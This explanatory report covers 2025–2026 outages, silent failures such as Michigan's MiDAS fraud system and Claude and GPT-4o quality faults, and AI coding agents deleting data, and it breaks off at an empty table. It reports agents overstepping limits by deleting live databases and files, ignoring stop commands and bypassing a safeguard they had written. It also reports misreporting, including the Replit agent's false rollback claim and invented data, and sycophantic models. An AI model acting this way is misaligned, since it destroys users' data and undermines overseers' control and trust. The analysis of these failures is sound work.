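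Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a change could not quickly undo one that was months old, so engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier code. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), they took each server out of service, restarted it, applied the update, restarted it again and put it back. They updated the servers in large groups, sometimes more than half a region at a time. The first part of the capacity was running the earlier code again by 7:20 UTC on 13 November, and the outage ended at 16:10 UTC, almost 24 hours after it began.

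Teams and several other services recovered earlier because, unlike Exchange Online, they could switch to a different gateway. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that in Britain some hospitals cancelled operations and the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals. It also cites one consultancy's estimate of about $7 billion in losses, which is probably very rough, since much of the delayed work could be done later.

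The defect had caused no disruption for three months before it coincided with the maintenance, the Teams shift and the peak traffic. Microsoft's report fairly points out that those three would have caused no disruption without the defect, but the rerouting turned some frozen servers into a global outage. The planned repairs reflect this. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) reports that the company will change how it distributes traffic, make its failure zones smaller and alter how Teams reacts to a fault. These changes should also help with the next defect.

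### Did AI bug-finding cause the November outages?

Several other outages followed within a week, including at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). Some current and former US officials suggested that hurried software fixes were a common cause. AI models now find flaws much faster than people could, so organisations have to install fixes before attackers can use the flaws, and the rushed fixes break things. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought this likelier than hacking, according to Townhall's *Top Intel Official Reveals Real Reason Behind Recent Tech Outages* (2026). Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, expected the repairs to take a couple of years.

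Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, made a weaker claim to a House committee on 18 November. *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he called the events "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". This would be true if every outage had come from routine work unrelated to AI. But he also told the committee that the rate of patching was increasing, and the day before he had said that companies were patching "on much larger scale", according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026).

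Microsoft said early on that its outage was "not related to cyber or AI", and its final report ruled out AI tools as a cause. These statements do not rule out the possibility that Microsoft was rushing to fix a flaw that somebody else's AI had found. However, Microsoft spread the July change over several weeks, and the change then ran for months, so it is hard to describe as a rushed patch. AI would still have played a distant part in the outage if the change fixed a security flaw that AI had found.

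The FAA's outage fits the claim even less well. On 13 November, a technician from the contractor L3Harris was installing a router at a communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas, after a failed attempt in October. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that the main fibre-optic line had an undetected defect. When the technician pressed on despite difficulties, excessive traffic flowed through a backup copper line. Older equipment on the network became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

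The trouble reached 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Some radio and radar kept working, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Airlines cancelled around 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stoppage.

Bedford called it "a bad installation". The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026) reports that L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, while HPE, the manufacturer's parent company, said its routers "did not fail". All three could be right, since two devices can each work as designed and still flood a network when connected. On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked for an independent investigation. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that L3Harris was replacing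 an ageing copper connection that was due to be discontinued. The work was maintenance, as Clayton said, but it had nothing to do with AI finding bugs.

The NSA outage best supports the claim. Clayton linked it to patching in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that most of the wider outages appeared to be linked to rapid patching with AI. It also notes that nobody had established whether AI or a person found the flaw in PHP. WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* quotes an NSA statement that described the work as "scheduled routine maintenance".

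A run of outages during maintenance is also weak evidence of anything new. Engineers' errors and hidden bugs already made up about 45% of the triggers in the cases that Huang and colleagues collected, all from before AI bug-finding. Journalists were also looking for more failures after two very large ones in two days. The United Airlines outage might have attracted little attention in another month, since it lasted 30 minutes and affected fewer than 150 flights.

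To test the claim properly, it helps to separate two effects:

expected outages = number of changes × chance that a change causes an outage

Suppose a bank makes 1,000 changes to its systems each month and one in 1,000 causes an outage. If AI bug-finding doubles the number of changes, the bank should expect two outages a month, even if its engineers are as careful as before. If haste also doubles the risk of each change, it should expect four. In The Daily Beast's *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages*, Clayton says "we are taking more systems down" than ever. His remark concerns only the number of changes, and it may well be true, but he gave no figures.

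Records from many organisations could show whether this claim is right. For each outage, investigators would need to know which change triggered it, whether that change fixed a security flaw, who or what found the flaw, and how much testing the fix received compared with an ordinary one. They would also need to count the changes that caused no trouble, before and after AI bug-finding became common. The claim gains support if urgent security fixes have become more frequent or fail more often than other changes, and it is wrong if neither is true. Even if the claim is right, slower patching might not help, because attackers can use an unfixed flaw to cause an outage.

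IBTimes UK reports that one recent urgent fix at Microsoft took five to six days to reach all the company's systems. According to the same report, Jason Henderson, the executive responsible for the core of Microsoft 365, wants urgent security fixes to go from detection to safe worldwide deployment within an hour. That would leave very little time to notice a bad fix before it is deployed worldwide.

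## Systems that keep running and give wrong results

Outages are hard to miss. When email stops working, users complain and engineers start on a repair. In a silent failure nothing looks wrong, so nobody starts a repair and the mistakes continue at the system's normal speed. The total depends on how long that lasts:

wrong decisions = decisions per day × share that are wrong × days until someone stops them

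A silent failure can last for years, because it often ends only when outsiders complain. Someone who receives a wrong decision has to realise it is wrong, suspect the system rather than themselves, and reach a person who can correct it. An outage may do more damage per hour, but it rarely lasts more than a day or two.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. MiDAS followed branching rules that the agency had written in advance and did not use machine learning. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and referred to its rules as "logic trees".

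A case usually began when an employer's wage records did not match a person's claim. MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, was found by default to have committed deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the person had indicated that any false information was unintentional. The program had no way to judge intent, which is the difference between fraud and an honest mistake.

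Some of the mismatches were false because, when an employer gave only a total for the quarter, the agency spread it evenly over the weeks. Suppose a cook earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Her $6,500 becomes $500 a week for all thirteen weeks, so she seems to have been working while she was claiming. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also point to a fault in importing data, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. If so, MiDAS often accused people based on incomplete information.

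The agency explained very little to the people it accused. Its new questionnaire dropped the earlier warning that not replying would lead to a fraud finding. After the finding, MiDAS sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and neither gave a reason for thinking the person had lied. In a third document, the agency demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff in the court case, was billed for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

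Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only after the deadline. MiDAS then issued payment demands and arranged for the tax authorities to hand over refunds. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

Another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, had moved, and her questionnaire and notices went to her old address. The system's log shows her cases going from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The state collected $5,983.71 from her. Mendyk conceded that she had reported her wages incorrectly and should have updated her address, but maintained that the wage error was unintentional.

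### Who noticed, and what the review found

There were several warnings about the system. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules. The consulting firm CSG had suggested that an examiner review each of the system's decisions. Michigan Public (2015) reported that two professors sent their concerns to the US Department of Labor. The clearest warning came from appeals, in which judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings, compared with 21% of the agency's other decisions, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

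Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in 2014, testified that she was unaware of any issues with MiDAS beyond the occasional hiccup. A later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quotes her testimony: "It did what we thought it was to do." She had the automatic fraud decisions switched off in August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. In its reply to the state audit in February 2016, the agency still pointed out that nobody had breached the MiDAS servers.

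*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports the results of the agency's complete review, in which staff re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. They reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator, about 44,000 in total. The computer alone had produced roughly 50 wrong findings a day for 22 months. The complete review is a better source than the 93% error rate often given in news reports, which comes from the agency's first review, of 22,427 findings (Associated Press, 2017).

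The review covered 49,910 people, including those whose fraud findings stood. According to the agency, most of the people it cleared had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The agency's earlier *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of reversals to averaged wages, which can't show that anyone was overpaid. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but both may be true because the 72% figure covers only some of the cases that staff had handled.

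Correcting the harm took far longer than the failure itself. In July 2017 the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WXYZ, a Detroit television station. In August the agency said it was refunding $20.8 million. In a class action for damages, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 to exclude everyone from whom the state had first taken money before 9 March 2015, and in 2022 it allowed the rest to seek damages. The State of Michigan (2022) explained both rulings when it announced a $20 million settlement. About 3,000 people shared in the settlement, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). A court gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began making findings.

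Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, a scheme known as Robodebt compared welfare payments with tax records. It spread a person's annual income evenly over fortnights, and if the result did not match what the person had reported, the government told them to explain the difference or repay. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. It found that government lawyers had warned before the launch that averaging would need a change in the law, and that the proposal to Cabinet left this out. In both countries the main fault was a rule that officials had chosen, so a programmer checking that the code followed the rule would not have found it.

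### Three bugs in Claude

Language models are prone to silent failure because a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. In 2025, an AI agent on the coding platform Replit covered up a failure by filling a database with invented people. In the next case, however, the faults were mostly in the ordinary software around the model.

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping bugs.

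From 5 August, the earliest bug sent some short requests for Sonnet 4, a version of Claude, to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long documents. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic misdirected many more, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The routing software also tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people got repeated poor answers while others got none.

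The second bug was a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August. A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking one of the more likely ones. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

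The third bug had been hidden since at least the previous December, when engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the list. Some steps in the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens first. Anthropic added a workaround. In late August it corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the third bug, a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The bug could come and go depending on whether an engineer had debugging tools switched on.

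Anthropic gives the share of requests affected only for the routing error. Its tests could easily miss a fault of that size. Suppose a model gets 80% of test questions right on a healthy server and 60% on a faulty one. If 0.8% of requests go to the faulty server, the average score drops by 0.16 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop. The test would need about 250,000 questions for the drop to be twice the size of the random variation. If 16% of requests go to the faulty server, the score drops by 3.2 points, which the 1,000-question test would probably show, provided its questions were routed the same way as users' requests.

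Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem because they were too noisy and because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to any one cause. Engineers also did not immediately connect the surge on 29 August with a routine traffic change. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

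### An update that users liked

OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 after its tests generally gave good results. The mistake happened because the tests measured the wrong thing, not because of noise.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

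Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The user trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so the same preference for agreeable answers that had distorted the training also made the trial look like a success. CrowdStrike's checks had a similar weakness, since they all relied on an assumption that was also in the faulty code.

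Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report flattery, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery before but had no test for it in its release process. It went ahead with the release because of the good results from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was quick for a silent failure, but a few days is a long time for someone in a mental health crisis to be talking to a model that encourages impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledges that the update could encourage such decisions but gives no estimate of how many people it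 harmed. It has since said that it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

### The same problem in 2026

Both companies had further trouble within a year. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another decline to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude Code did before answering, to reduce long delays. Its tests showed only a slight loss of quality, but users complained, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
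- On 26 March, it released a feature to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things. Anthropic corrected this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of tests had shown no harm. A broader set later included one test with a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

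The first change was a deliberate trade-off that Anthropic explained to users at the time. The memory bug was more clearly a failure, and human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and the company's own use of the product all missed it. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside Anthropic, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Meanwhile, an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms match closely.

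OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a less serious failure, in which ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI found that a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds of the uses of "goblin", but the overuse also spread to responses without it. One likely reason is that OpenAI trained its models further on some of their own answers. GPT-5.5 also overused the word, because its training had started before anyone found the cause.

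OpenAI did not discover the goblins through a failing test, and they did no harm beyond some annoyance. They were also easy to investigate, because anyone can count how often a word appears. If a badly chosen reward had made a model slightly too confident about medicine, investigators would have had no such word to search for.

### What a useful check would have looked like

In all these cases, the measures the operator was watching stayed normal while what mattered got worse. A check is useful only if wrong output would change its result. MiDAS's servers would have been just as secure if every fraud finding had been false, and the fault in GPT-4o could itself raise the model's ratings.

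Some of these failures would have taken far more work to detect than others. I would call MiDAS an easy case and the routing error in Claude a hard one. If Michigan's examiners had picked ten of MiDAS's findings at random each month and investigated them properly, they could have expected eight or nine wrong ones in the first batch, since 85% of findings were wrong. They would have needed to speak to the claimants, though, because staff who applied the agency's logic trees to the same file would have reached the same wrong answer.

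Users' complaints may be the best signal available for hard cases, and both Anthropic and OpenAI credit them. But complaints are unreliable too. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that when users said OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, was getting worse, its team investigated and found several small issues but no large one that would explain a steady decline. Complaints also depend on people recognising a bad answer, and users who would easily notice a Thai word in an English sentence may give flattery a thumbs-up.

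### Don't human offices make silent mistakes too?

People also make wrong fraud findings, as Michigan's own figures show. The agency reversed 44% of the fraud findings that an investigator had handled. In the year to September 2016, when trained staff were again making the fraud decisions, judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency's decisions that came before them. The reversal rate for automated findings was higher, at 85%, but this is poor evidence that people are more accurate, because the investigators may have received different kinds of cases. Automation still made the problem worse in Michigan, for reasons that have little to do with the error rate of a single decision.

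MiDAS worked quickly, making about 60 fraud findings a day without staff, usually at night. Enough examiners could have matched that speed, but each would have thought about some of the people accused, and some would have hesitated. CSG had complained that staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too punitive, and advised the agency to change this culture, but in hindsight the reluctance was protecting people.

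MiDAS also applied the same bad rule to everyone, while human examiners make different mistakes from one another. One phones the claimant and another doesn't, so two people with the same facts may get different results. That is unfair, but it limits how far any one mistake spreads, and the contrast can alert a supervisor. Mistakes from a uniform rule are easier to correct afterwards, because an agency that finds the bad rule can switch it off at once and look up the cases it affected. It is much harder to trace the decisions of one careless examiner who left years ago.

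Appealing was difficult partly because of ordinary administrative failures that could have happened without automation. A state audit found that about 90% of calls to the unemployment line went unanswered during a period in 2014, according to a press release from the Michigan House Democrats, although the agency put the figure at 50% by counting unique calls. Automation also added to the workload. MiDAS could send one person five or six notices where staff had once sent one, followed by a fraud finding for each, and the backlog of appeals passed 26,000 cases in April 2015. People appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings, so the judges, who rejected nearly all the findings that reached them, saw only a small part of the problem.

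The agency can make appeals easier without giving up automation. The settlement described in its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) requires it to make reasonable attempts to contact claimants, send fraud findings by post as well as email, and delay collection while an appeal is pending. Mendyk's letters would still have gone to the wrong address, but an examiner trying to reach her might have discovered the mistake before the state took her wages.

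## AI agents that delete or damage what they were given access to

MiDAS made wrong fraud findings for 22 months before anyone switched it off, but an AI agent can do serious damage with one command, and its user may find out only after files are gone. In the cases below, nobody attacked the agent or asked it to destroy anything of value. Most were doing routine work, such as fixing a login problem or tidying a folder of photographs.

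### How a routine task leads to a deletion

The damage often starts when an agent meets an obstacle, such as a failed command. The error message becomes part of the input for the agent's next step, and the model proposes a way around the problem. Deleting something and recreating it is a common repair in software work, and a good one if the thing is disposable.

Agents can cause damage when they misjudge what a command will affect. In February 2026, the developer Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. Landymore reports in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* that the agent ran a delete command on a folder it had misidentified as separate and empty, removing 15 years of her photographs. Davidov recovered them from an earlier iCloud backup.

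In September, Claude Code deleted 48,218 of a developer's live files in under two minutes, according to TechRadar's *I broke something*. He had told it to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. One of the test folders contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to other places on the disk. The agent's clean-up followed the junctions and deleted the live files along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to delete.

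A mistaken command can do damage only if the agent has permission to carry it out and the receiving system executes it without requiring confirmation. On a personal computer, an agent often runs with its user's permissions, so it can delete whatever the user can. In a company, it needs a credential, which may give access to far more than the task requires. These conditions are common, and all were present at a small American company in the spring of 2026.

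### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a company that rents out servers and storage. On Friday 24 April, an agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes should not reach customers. The agent was Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

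The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened while he still believed that months of data were gone:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it was using did not match what the system expected.
2. To fix this, it set out to delete a volume, a unit of storage that works like a disk drive. Nobody had suggested deleting anything.
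3. It searched for an API token, a string that lets one program give orders to another, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation, including deletions.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database.
5. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The volume's backups disappeared with it.

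Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms, which were Crane's customers, had no record of them. He restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab agrees on the sequence of events but disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token had unlimited power. He says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF, a blog about software blunders, tried the process and found that even the narrowest token could do anything within one environment. A token that could change domains in the live environment could therefore delete storage there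 too, so choosing a narrower one might not have saved the database.

### What PocketOS lost

Crane said that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, and he quoted its documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups." According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer, and Railway also keeps separate copies off site in case of disasters. The two accounts are mostly compatible, because the backups were useless to the customer once they disappeared along with the data, while copies survived where Railway's staff could reach them.

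On Monday 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Railway says that PocketOS has all its data back, so probably little or no data was permanently lost. The harm was a weekend without recent bookings and a lot of manual work for people who had no dealings with Railway.

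Summaries that rely on Crane's first post make the incident sound worse than it was. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry with AI-generated text in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, still lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had been waiting for Railway to say whether it could recover the data, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup.

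An *irreversible action* is one whose effect nobody can undo with acceptable effort or expense. Only Railway could reverse this deletion, and it did not know that it could for at least 30 hours. If someone had deleted the same volume through Railway's website, the customer would have had 48 hours to undo it. Reversibility depended on the route the command took, and the agent used one that gave the customer no way to undo the deletion. Railway has since added the same 48-hour undo period to that route.

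### Replit, July 2025

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. On the ninth day of the project, he found that the agent had deleted a live company database.

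The agent then wrongly said that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data, Fortune (2025) reported. The OECD's monitor again doesn't match what happened, since its *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss.

The same entry describes the agent's invented data as an attempt to hide the deletion, but at least some of it must have had another cause. In the day-by-day account by Tom's Hardware, Lemkin was already complaining about made-up data before the ninth day. That earlier data was a silent failure of the kind the previous section described, separate from the deletion.

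Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable and should never be possible" and offered the customer a refund, according to SFist (2025). He blamed the agent's access to the live database during development work. Replit began automatically separating development work from the live database, improved its rollback, and started work on a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them.

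### Why an agent's "confession" is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, writing among other things, "I guessed instead of verifying". Crane presented this as the agent going on the record. The Replit agent gave Lemkin a similar account, writing that it had "panicked".

A language model answers this question as it answers any other, by writing a plausible continuation of the conversation so far. In Crane's case, that conversation included the safety rules, the commands the agent had run and a demand for an explanation. Nothing ensures that the answer matches whatever inside the network led to the deletion. The Daily WTF remarks that the agent would also confess to killing President Kennedy if asked the right question. Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the database without permission during a freeze, so his question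 already contained the charge. As Live Science notes, earlier studies have found that agents can be sycophantic, and an abject apology is probably what an angry customer expects to read.

The Replit case offers a rough check on how far to trust such statements. The agent said that it had panicked and that a rollback would not work. Lemkin could test the claim about the rollback, and it was false.

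Still, parts of a confession can be accurate. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation before running the command. Someone could confirm this from the log of its actions, but the evidence would then be the log rather than the confession. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which is harder to check. Such a guess would explain the command, but the agent could have written the same sentence even if its earlier processing had not involved the difference between staging and live data.

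An investigator would learn more by reading what the model wrote before the deletion, and still more by repeating the event. The investigator could run the same model from the same starting point a hundred times in a sealed copy of the system. If it deleted the volume in thirty runs, the investigator could label the volume as live data, or remove the file containing the token, and repeat the test. Comparing the results would show which conditions made the deletion more likely, without relying on the model's description of itself.

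### Why an instruction is not a restriction

PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules, and Cursor had added its own. Crane concluded that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and he is right, because a prompt can influence what an agent does but can't block its actions.

In the loop from the first section, the model M produces an action and a separate step, exec, carries it out. A written rule is part of the input to M. It makes some actions less likely, sometimes much less likely, but M can still produce them. An enforced restriction is part of exec. If Railway's system had refused deletions from a token meant for web domains, it would have refused this one whatever text the model had produced. But the system received a valid token and a request to delete, and it did not check Cursor's rules.

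Rules in ordinary language also have gaps. The one that the PocketOS agent quoted in its confession forbids destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume is not a Git command, so the rule does not literally forbid it. Any sensible employee would treat the deletion as covered by the rule's purpose, and a language model often would too, but not reliably enough for the rule to be the only safeguard on a company's database.

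Even an agent that always tried to follow instructions could delete files by mistake. The developer who lost 48,218 files had told the agent to leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar, it deleted them because it treated the junctions as ordinary folders. Stronger wording would not have corrected that mistake.

A stop command typed during a task is just more text for the model to process. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main email account after it had worked well on a test account. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued despite her commands to stop, according to 24 Канал's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*.

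Enforced restrictions can have bugs too. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which an agent deleted files and shut down programs in Cursor's planning mode, which is supposed to stop agents from changing anything. A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug. But engineers can usually fix such bugs permanently, as CrowdStrike did with its miscounted inputs.

It also matters who builds the restriction. In August 2026 Claude was testing a script for the developer Sebastien Guillemot, meant to delete temporary files safely. The test correctly identified his home directory as one the script must never delete. Then the test's clean-up step, which reused the same variable name, deleted that directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he recovered most of it. Claude had written the safeguard and also ran the code that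 bypassed it. If Guillemot had run the test under a separate user account with no right to change his files, the same bug would have produced an error message.

### Amazon's agents, and its answer

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. It affected one region, in mainland China.

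Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon did not dispute the newspaper's account of what Kiro had done. According to Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that AWS made peer review mandatory only afterwards. The Financial Times also reported a second AWS outage involving an AI tool, which Amazon says took place in another part of the company.

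The company's spokesperson said it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", but by the newspaper's account, Kiro chose the action that caused the December outage. The access settings made the deletion possible but don't explain why it was attempted. The argument is more reasonable for a count of outages involving AI tools, which proves very little about their safety. Amazon reportedly wants 80% of its developers to use AI coding tools every week. If such tools are used in 80% of all changes, they will also be involved in about 80% of the outages that changes cause, even if they are exactly as safe as people.

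Amazon's later outages are a weaker example. Its shopping site had four serious outages in one week in March 2026, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. A failure on 2 March reportedly lost 120,000 orders, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer run of incidents, and that someone removed the phrase before the meeting to discuss it.

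Amazon says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. It says that in that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki. If so, the failure was like a chatbot's, since the tool gave a wrong answer and a person acted on it.

Accounts of Amazon's remedy also conflict. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* says that senior engineers must now review AI-assisted changes, while Amazon denies adding any approval rule for engineers who use AI tools. Both may be referring to the 90-day reset, which The Safety Mag describes as stricter review of critical code changes in general.

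In October 2026, the Swedish television channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the edit. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the backup had failed but the raw footage survived.

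According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first reported a technical fault, then said that no AI agent had acted on its own, and finally blamed the "human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI". That last statement could describe an employee who gave an agent too much access or one who deleted the wrong folder by hand. Until TV4 or Mastiff says more, this is at most a probable case of deletion by an AI agent.

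### The dispute over blame

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane mainly blamed Railway and Cursor, while many readers blamed Crane for giving an agent too much access. Information Age reports that he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." That is a weak defence, because his company had left a working token in a file that the agent could read. The company had also relied on one provider for both its data and its recent backups. The Daily WTF makes both points and adds that Railway had disclosed in its documentation how its backups worked.

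The blog is less convincing about Cursor, because the safeguard it describes may never have applied. It says that Cursor asks for human approval before an agent uses an outside company's connector, unless the customer has switched this off, and it assumes that PocketOS had. The agent sent the request with curl, a general-purpose program for contacting web servers, rather than through Railway's connector. Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, also advertises guardrails that "can stop shell executions" which would destroy live systems, and a curl command is a shell execution. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

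Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself. The Daily WTF doubts this idea because most cloud hosts carry out any request with a valid credential, and many of these requests come from scheduled programs with nobody present to confirm them. This is a fair objection to confirmations, but it does not justify deleting live data with no way to recover it.

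It may help to see the deletion as a product of several chances, each of which somebody could have reduced. The numbers here are invented, and each chance assumes that the conditions above it have already occurred:

| Condition | Chance | Who can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
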